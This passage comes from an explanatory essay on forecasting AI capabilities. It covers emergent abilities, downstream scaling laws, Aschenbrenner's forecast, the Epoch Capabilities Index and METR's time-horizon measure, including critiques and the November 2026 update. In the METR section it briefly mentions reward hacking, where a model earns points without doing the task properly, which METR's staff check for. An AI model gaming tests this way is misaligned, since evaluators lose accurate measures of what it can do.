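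Newer evidence suggests that some abilities do arrive abruptly. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), models acquire certain abilities at random points in training, when they learn which earlier parts of a text to draw on. When the researchers copied those learned patterns into an earlier version of a model, the ability could appear there too. Larger models acquired the abilities more often and earlier. This could reconcile the two views, since an average over many training runs would rise smoothly even if each run jumped. A company that trains only one very large model could therefore still see an ability appear suddenly.

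### Predicting a task from the loss

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to find out why test scores are still so hard to forecast. On one benchmark, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer rose reliably with computing power for about 90% of questions. The share fell to about 40% when they compared that probability with the probabilities of the wrong answers.

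Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and a tempting wrong answer 5%, while a bigger model gives them 20% and 25%. The bigger model is better at predicting the right answer, but it picks the wrong one. The Brier score has the same problem because it also depends on the probabilities given to wrong answers. So the gentler scoring that made the jumps disappear in 2023 didn't make these scores predictable.

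Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear law in only 39% of cases. This low rate is discouraging for forecasts of particular abilities, and it is probably the most useful single figure for judging them. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the setup could completely alter the trend.

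*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, describes other work in which loss did correspond to ability across changes in model size and design, as long as the training data stayed the same. But companies keep changing their data. In *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), models trained with equal computing power on different data performed differently on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. A company therefore can't safely apply a curve from its last generation of models to the next if it has changed the training data.

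Average performance over many tasks is easier to predict than performance on single tasks, some of which level off or get worse as models grow. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a small network that forecasts accuracy on each task from the loss on individual tokens. Its predictions were 44% better than those of standard curves across 66 tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes how Snell and colleagues forecast abilities that haven't appeared yet. They gave smaller models extra training on a task so that the ability appeared sooner, and used the results to estimate when it would appear without that training. A safety team could try this on a dangerous task before its company trained a larger model, if it already knew which task to worry about.

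### "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay whose forecast, based on growth in computing power, reached far beyond AI researchers. OpenAI had fired him that April, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, and he says this was because he had sought outside feedback on a safety document. He published the essay as he launched an investment fund for AGI, which gave him a financial interest in the forecast but doesn't make it wrong.

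Aschenbrenner counted orders of magnitude. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) gives his rates as about half an order of magnitude a year from more computing power and another half from more efficient algorithms. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2, so the two gains together multiply "effective" computing power by ten each year and by 10,000 in four years. He then added "unhobbling", meaning gains from turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out work.

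Aschenbrenner (2024) described the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as going from a preschooler to a smart high schooler, and argued that another jump of the same size would make AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He wrote that the people he had learned from "trusted the trendlines" and had been right about recent years, but that it remained to be seen whether they would be right about the next few. Their record is his best argument, and he could cite cases like Word in Context to support it.

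The vertical axis is the weakest part of the chart. Computing power has units, but no test places a model on a scale from preschooler to high schooler, and the comparison hides how uneven the models' abilities were. GPT-4o, released the same year as the essay, was good at grade-school word problems but failed nearly all of Chollet's first set of grid puzzles. The scaling law doesn't provide such a scale either, because it predicts loss.

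Growth in computing power, the horizontal axis, could also run into limits. At Aschenbrenner's rate, physical computing power grows a hundredfold in four years. By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, that requires about ten times as much text, and they had already warned in 2022 that further growth would need far more data than developers were using. Spending must also rise unless chips get cheaper just as fast. The returns on extra computing power diminish too. By Epoch's constants, a hundredfold increase removes a little over half of the avoidable loss, and nobody knows how much ability that adds.

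### Progress the formula leaves out

Since the essay appeared, developers have put much more effort into two methods that the Chinchilla formula doesn't cover. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The other is letting the model do more computation before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview combined both in September 2024, and such reasoning models have since become standard.

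More computation at answer time can raise scores a lot, but with diminishing returns. On the first ARC test, o3-preview gained only about 12 points for roughly 175 times the cost per puzzle. Reinforcement learning may ease the shortage of training text, since a model can generate its own attempts, but it works most easily where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Progress in those fields is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI will improve at everything else.

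This shift fits Aschenbrenner's idea of unhobbling quite well, and his deadline hasn't passed. But the shift also makes his chart harder to check, because unhobbling has no unit and could account for almost any gain that computing power and algorithms don't explain. Forecasters who want to track ability over time now have to measure ability itself, for example by combining many benchmark results, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does.

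## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the attempt to combine many tests

No single benchmark lasts long enough to track AI progress over several years. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K's grade-school problems and 1% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 91% on the mock AIME and 27% on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath. A chart of any one of these tests would be nearly flat for years, because models either could hardly do the problems or had little left to gain. Epoch AI, which published the scores, says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from about 40 benchmarks into one number per model, so that a trend can continue after individual tests saturate.

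### How Epoch joins the tests

The educational-testing formula that Desai and colleagues used on single questions can also compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied it to whole benchmarks and added a slope:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the capability of the model.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark. A model with C equal to D should score 50%.
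- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. It is low when a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the values for two benchmarks that happen to be equally difficult, WeirdML (unusual machine learning tasks) and ARC-AGI.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (D) | 145.4 | 145.4 |
| Slope (α) | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
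| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |

Suppose model A has taken only WeirdML and scored 39%, while model B has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72%. Their raw scores can't be compared because they come from different tests, but the formula can be solved for capability. A model that scores p has a capability of D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α. For A this is 145.4 − 0.447/0.08, or about 139.8. For B it is 145.4 + 0.944/0.21, or about 149.9. So B is about ten points ahead.

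The difficulties and slopes are estimated from the scores of other models tested on several of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They used software to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing those scores. They didn't give it release dates or computing power, so the method doesn't assume that newer models are better.

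The scale is arbitrary. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would put a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would put it at 176, give or take 4. GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on Tier 4, so the test helps little in measuring how far it is ahead of earlier models.

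The index ranks Google's models, and Google DeepMind paid for the 2025 paper. Two Google DeepMind researchers also helped write it. Epoch AI's *Overview* says that Epoch has full rights over the index, and the index's code is public.

### Fourteen points a year

Epoch AI fitted straight lines through the models that had the highest score when they came out, using data from September 1, 2026. These are some of them:

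| Model | Release | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The line rises by 6 points a year for models without long written reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by 14 points a year for reasoning models, from September 2024 onward. A straight line between the first and last record-holders among the reasoning models rises by about 15 points a year. The ranges are wide enough that a lead of a point or two between rival companies means little, but much too narrow to account for a rise of 26 points in under two years.

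The effect of one ECI point on a model's score depends on the benchmark. Each extra point multiplies the model's odds of success by e^α, which is 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI. If the index rose 14 points in a year, a top score of 50% would rise to about 75% on WeirdML and about 95% on ARC-AGI. The same year of steady progress on WeirdML would therefore look like a leap to someone watching only ARC-AGI.

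The scale has no true zero, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. Epoch AI says that the scale is linear and that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that this equality comes from the choice of curve. On every benchmark, the S-shaped curve in the formula makes a rise in score from 27% to 50% count as much as one from 50% to 73%. Other curves can fit the scores equally well and would space the models differently.

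I think Lewis is right about this, but it matters less for the overall trend than it might seem. He points out that replacing the scores with plain rankings gives a similar picture, with a correlation of about 0.97. No reasonable choice of curve would rank GPT-4 above GPT-5. The choice matters more for claims about whether progress has sped up or slowed down, since those depend on the spacing between scores.

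### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Ho and colleagues found a change in the pace of progress in about April 2024. The best models gained 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as much, on the paper's original scale. On the current scale, the rates are roughly 8 and 16 points a year. The increase fell just short of the researchers' threshold of a twofold rise. When they tested the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

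Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the acceleration, but Lewis offers another. From 2024 on, researchers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are what reasoning models do best, so the index may exaggerate how much models improved overall. Lewis finds that benchmarks from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, shows no acceleration when Epoch analyzes it alone.

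Lewis calls his evidence "far from conclusive", and both explanations could be true, since reasoning models could be a real advance that the new tests exaggerate. To separate the two, researchers would need a fixed set of benchmarks that is hard enough for current models, easy enough for those of 2023, and not chosen with reasoning in mind. Epoch needed the index because few such tests exist.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests avoiding the issue by tracking milestones and putting samples of different models' work side by side. This is a good way to show people what has changed, but it doesn't give a rate forecasters can extend. Ho and colleagues tested how well such an extension would have worked in the past. A line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year. They chose that date as the hardest case because it was just before reasoning models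 took over.

### Which errors average out

The index can only be as good as the scores that go into it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, makes the hopeful case that many flawed tests can together give a good estimate, by the law of large numbers. This works for mistakes that differ from test to test. Suppose each of k benchmarks misjudges a model by s points in its own direction, while a shared error of t points affects them all. The typical error of the average is then

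√(s²/k + t²)

If s is 6 and t is 2, a single benchmark is off by about 6.3 points and 40 benchmarks together by about 2.2. Using 400 would reduce the error only to about 2.0, because the shared error remains.

Random variation in scores is the easiest problem to average out. Epoch runs most models 16 times on some of its shorter tests. Server failures, like those that hurt Grok 4 on FrontierMath, affect one model on one test, so they should have a limited effect on a combined score.

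Wrong answer keys usually have little effect on the ranking of models, as with the errors in FrontierMath, but they can distort the scale. If an error affects all models equally, the fit can treat it as extra difficulty, but the error also limits the highest score a model can get. If a tenth of a test's answers were wrong, a model that would otherwise score 99% would score about 89%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, the model would then look about 12 index points less capable if nobody corrected for that limit.

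The way a test is set up can raise or lower scores for all of a company's models together. Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from two harnesses. Ho and colleagues took many scores from outside sources, which generally didn't use the same harness for every model. Even on an ordinary test, Epoch AI once measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, which differed from another published score, and attributed the difference to settings. It couldn't find the exact cause because people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt they used.

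Companies can also choose which results to publish. Kearns cites work by Singh and colleagues showing that selective reporting distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Epoch leaves out tests that produce chess-style ratings, so the distortion found on Chatbot Arena shouldn't affect the index. But Epoch uses some scores from developers' own reports. To limit the bias, it adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favorable to the company.

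Training for the tests is the most serious shared error, because a company can prepare a model for many benchmarks at once. Epoch says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are. A stable ranking of models also doesn't guarantee that the trend is right. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, reports that dropping the benchmarks suspected of contamination from a price index built from benchmark scores barely changed the ranking (a correlation of 0.998) but shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year, or a factor of about 1.6.

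The choice of benchmarks introduces a bias that no amount of averaging removes. Ho and colleagues say that theirs probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general lack realism. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch added 34 of them to build a separate cyber index. Even the way someone packages the questions matters. If a benchmark's creators split it into two similar halves and published them separately, it would count about twice as much. (Anthropic has an internal version of the index with mostly private benchmarks, according to the profile page *Epoch AI*, and its scores aren't comparable with the public ones.)

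### Testing for a single ability

Epoch's formula gives each model a single capability score. Ho and colleagues know this is a simplification, and the formula's prediction errors show where it fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Greg Burnham of Epoch found that two dimensions explained most of the variation in similar data. One roughly matched the index, and he called the other "Claudiness", meaning good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

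Researchers usually study this question with factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human test scores. If one hidden factor drives the results of two tests, and it correlates 0.9 with one and 0.8 with the other, the tests should correlate 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with each other. From a table of correlations, the analyst infers how many factors are needed to explain it.

Different teams have found very different numbers of factors. As Zhu recounts, Burnell and colleagues found three in 29 models, while Maimon and colleagues found eight in 60. Ilić and Gignac found one general factor in 591. The statistical rule for deciding when to stop adding factors explains part of the variation. The *ADELE technical blog* also cites changes over time in the mix of AI systems that researchers have tested.

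Kearns used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, to examine whether the dominant factor was an ability at all. An ordinary factor analysis produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared, but this factor closely tracked the models' parameter counts. Size explained some of the agreement between tests but far from all of it, since their average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that was predictable from size.

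Kearns then built a statistical model in which an AI model's size affects several abilities, and those abilities affect its test scores with some measurement error. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis after accounting for the complexity of each statistical model. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than a scaling-law approach did. This suggests that more than one ability is worth measuring, at least among the models on that leaderboard.

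Zhu examined the question using newer models, with hypotheses and thresholds fixed in advance. The data came from the July 6, 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model through the same harness. The leaderboard had scores on all twelve benchmarks for 96 model configurations, some of them the same model on different reasoning settings. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or the use of software tools, and Zhu wanted to know whether these "economic" tests measure something that exam-style tests miss.

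By the usual standard, the economic tests don't form a factor of their own. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average. Zhu compared the strength of each possible factor with what random data would produce. The leading factor came out at 9.53, against 1.79 for random data, but the next reached only 0.91, against 1.57, so only the first met the standard.

Zhu got a different answer from a prediction test, which hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%, a small but statistically reliable improvement. The improvement disappeared with another family of prediction methods, though those fitted the data less well. The three factors also helped predict the exam-style benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specific to paid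 work. Zhu didn't hide all four economic benchmarks at once, which would have been a harder test of whether exam scores alone can predict them.

Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. When Zhu removed the effect of date from every score, that factor's share of the common variation in a three-factor version fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This 14.9-point drop was just short of the 15 points set in advance, and the uncertainty range included no drop. The adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are better in many ways.

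### A common factor and general intelligence

Correlations between benchmark scores show only that something makes the scores rise together. They don't establish that this common factor is general intelligence, which is how some psychologists interpret the similar pattern in human test scores. A factor analysis of city statistics would also find one dominant factor, population, because large cities have more hospitals, theaters and burglaries than small ones.

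Several things could explain why language models' scores on different tests are correlated. Newer models are usually built with more computing power and better training data, which could improve many separate skills at once. Companies also prepare their models for the same well-known benchmarks. A broad ability to solve unfamiliar problems would produce the same correlations, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

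A factor also describes how the tested models differ, so it can't reveal something they all lack. For example, the near-total failure on the unsolved Erdős problems would add almost nothing to a table of correlations, even though many people consider the ability to solve open problems part of intelligence. Relatedly, Lewis expects that a common factor would be much weaker if humans took the AI benchmarks and AI systems took human IQ tests, because each set of tests suits the group it was made for.

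The factor is still useful. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' single number accounted for about 81% of the variation between models, although it had been fitted to those same scores. A buyer who wants one model for many test-like tasks could reasonably start with the index. To establish that it measures general ability, researchers would have to show that it predicts success at tasks unlike benchmarks. Zhu's tests don't go beyond the leaderboard, and the economic benchmarks only imitate paid work, so researchers still have to compare the scores with independent assessments of real professional tasks.

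## METR's time horizon and the length of tasks AI can complete

The Epoch index has no natural unit, and most of the tests behind it resemble exams. METR's time horizon is expressed in hours or minutes, and its tasks are less like exams. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR expects a model with a two-hour time horizon to succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

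Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon measure in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). They found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Safety researchers have since used METR's chart of this trend to argue that AI could soon do projects that take people weeks. Critics say the tasks are too tidy, the estimates of how long they take people too rough and the required success rate too low to support such forecasts. METR's staff agree with much of this and have published some of the most detailed criticism of the chart.

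### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR chose to measure task length because AI agents (models that use tools over many steps) seemed to have more trouble stringing steps together than completing single ones. The January 2026 version of its suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks: 66 very short ones, 157 from a collection called HCAST, and five AI research problems from another called RE-Bench. The tasks take humans from about a second to over 20 hours, and most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

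A task counts as long only if it is hard to split into shorter ones. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour math problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to do it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one baseliner takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. When METR has no successful human attempt, a researcher usually estimates the task's length.

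Each model attempts each task several times, typically six or eight, and software marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's staff also look for reward hacking, in which a model earns the points without doing the task properly. They then fit a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which is its 50% horizon.
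- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The fitting software looks for the h and β that make the model's actual passes and fails most likely. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so 16 variations on one problem count as much as four unrelated tasks. Rearranging the curve gives the horizon for any success rate p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

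On the original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. For a success rate of 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β). Solving for the slope gives β = ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.58. The curve then implies these success rates:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
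| 15 minutes | 85% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

So a model with a horizon of nearly five hours would still fail about one in seven 15-minute tasks, and would complete more than a quarter of the tasks that take a person three working days.

A 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon measures how long tasks take humans, though people often mistake it for how long an AI can work by itself. An AI agent that completes a task usually does so several times faster than a person.

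### From four minutes to sixteen hours

In January 2026 METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models on the larger suite. These are five of them, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
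| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

The new tasks made GPT-4 look weaker and recent models look stronger, which steepened the trend. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR reused its old figures for the earliest models in that calculation. METR considers the new suite an improvement but thinks its tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A forecaster using the chart in January could therefore have found a noticeably faster trend even though no new model had come out.

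METR changed its harness at the same time, which had a smaller effect overall. On the original tasks, Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 289 minutes to 270 with the new harness, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. METR now puts its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, after correcting a calculation error on March 3. The fitting software had included a penalty on β that made every curve slightly too shallow, which overstated the 50% horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures in the table are somewhat high for the newest models. A 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, which takes weeks at the trend's rate of growth.

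Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but didn't consider its time-horizon figures robust. By then the task suite, like a saturated benchmark, could no longer reliably measure the most capable models, even though a time horizon has no maximum.

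### How much the top of the chart can shift

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. In the January suite, only 31 tasks were estimated to take eight hours or more, and none took more than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ended. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein on this: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

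METR calculates its intervals by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts many times and refitting the curve each time. For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, this gave a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the method's main authors wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

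The shape of the curve adds further uncertainty. Language models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which a steep curve treats as almost impossible. Fitting those failures flattens the curve, and a flatter curve can cross 50% at a much longer task length. In March a researcher at METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better, the headline 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

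Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans probably inflate the top horizons too, because the tasks with the longest estimates tend to be ones whose lengths were overestimated. One attempt to correct for this would lower those horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0% to 60%.

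These errors are large when judging what one model can do, but they matter less when estimating a date. Cutting a horizon from 12 hours to 9 removes 0.4 of a doubling, which would delay a forecast by about six weeks if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

### Tidy tasks and rough human times

Nathan Witkin has criticized the chart for relying on unrealistic tasks and on a small, unrepresentative group of baseliners. METR largely agrees that the tasks are unrealistic. It makes them self-contained and clearly specified to be fair to the AI and the baseliners, but most real work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of an existing project. METR advises people to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer. An employee who knew the project might finish it much sooner.

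The tidiness of the tasks affects AI performance as well as the human times. METR found in its original paper that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check. According to the January note, anything software can grade automatically can also become training material for reinforcement learning. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies build for training, which is hard. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) says early field data suggest a large gap between benchmark and real-world performance. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks in October.

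The baseliners are professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Using them would shorten the human times and therefore the models' horizons.

Another of METR's choices may make tasks look shorter than they are. METR bases its human times only on successful attempts, because baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. But if someone works for six hours and gives up, that is some evidence that the task takes more than six hours. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the failed attempts, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The human times could be too long or too short.

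METR's best defense is that a constant error doesn't change the trend. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be too, but the doubling time would be the same. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between baseliners moved horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast date by a little over four months.

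This defense doesn't apply to an error that grows with task length. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR's Tom Cunningham has warned that a consistent mistake in those estimates could distort how much progress appears to have sped up in 2025. GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 came out about 35 months apart. If GPT-4's time horizon of 3.5 minutes is right but Opus 4.6's should be 6 hours instead of 12, the doubling time between them would be 5.2 months instead of 4.6. Progress would still be fast, but a forecast several doublings ahead would shift by months.

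ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility, which he couldn't test, that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the doubling time would be wrong too. METR could check this with its existing data on who attempted which tasks.

### The 50% bar and the focus on software

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis object to the 50% success rate and to the chart's focus on software. METR agrees that a 50% horizon of five hours doesn't mean people can hand over five-hour tasks. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double how much work people can automate, because an AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention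 takes longer.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it can't measure one with its current tasks. It would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would fail to reach 99% and seem to have a horizon of zero. The existing curve can't be used instead, because the 99% horizon it gives depends almost entirely on how a model did on the shortest tasks. With the slope calculated above, that horizon is about seven seconds for Opus 4.5.

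METR also argues that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, so horizons at higher success rates should too. That's reasonable, but the two trends aren't independent evidence because METR derives both from the same two-parameter curve. METR acknowledges in its January note that improving on very long tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, since those successes flatten the curve.

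Requiring a higher success rate also means a model takes longer to reach a given task length, even if the growth rate is the same. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If the slope stays the same, the 80% horizon needs 3.4 more doublings to reach the length of the 50% horizon. That takes about a year at 3.6 months per doubling and nearly two years at 6.8. A company that needs reliable work should therefore expect to wait much longer than the headline 50% horizon suggests.

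METR has also applied the method beyond software, to nine benchmarks covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. METR's *Featured Research* describes the rates of improvement as generally similar to the seven-month doubling time in the original work. The time horizons themselves were very different. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were bad at interpreting what was on the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

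If the time horizon for computer use also doubles every seven months, a gap of 40 to 100 times means that it lags the software time horizon by about three to four years. The software trend is therefore a poor guide to when AI could do office work in general, though it may still be the most important trend for safety researchers who worry about AI speeding up its own development.

A result from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, is harder for METR to explain. OpenAI found that a job's price didn't correlate with whether a model could do it. Price should roughly reflect the hours involved, so success should have fallen as the price rose. The January note says its author still doesn't know why it didn't. Task length predicts success well on METR's suite, but evidently not on every set of programming tasks.

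### Whether companies could game the chart

A critique on LessWrong raised the concern that METR had few long tasks and that companies might train for the kinds it used. METR responded to the shortage by increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also keeps most of the suite private and asks developers not to train on the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite and include all five from RE-Bench.

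For most models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6 is a striking exception, since its horizon falls by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench:

| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small chat model with reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Speed up a model that writes Rust programs | 25% | 100% |
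| Work out a small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model's embeddings | 50% | 100% |

(The descriptions are based on METR's short task names.)

Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, but METR has to take a company's word for what went into the training data. METR thinks the successes are legitimate because Opus 4.6 does particularly well on other optimization problems. That is evidence against memorized answers, but the model would also do well on those problems if Anthropic had trained it on many similar ones. METR says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they provide access and free use of their models.

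Whatever the cause, a handful of tasks accounted for nearly five hours of a 12-hour horizon. This supports the LessWrong critique's complaint about small samples more than it supports the suspicion of cheating.

### The November 2026 update

METR tried to address several of these problems in new evaluations of public models, published on November 20. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) focused on abilities that matter for automating AI research. They added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

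On tasks that software can check, the exponential trend continued. Drawing on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to Astra's 40 hours in September would be a similar rate, doubling about every four months, but the two numbers come from different sets of tasks, so the agreement is only a rough check.

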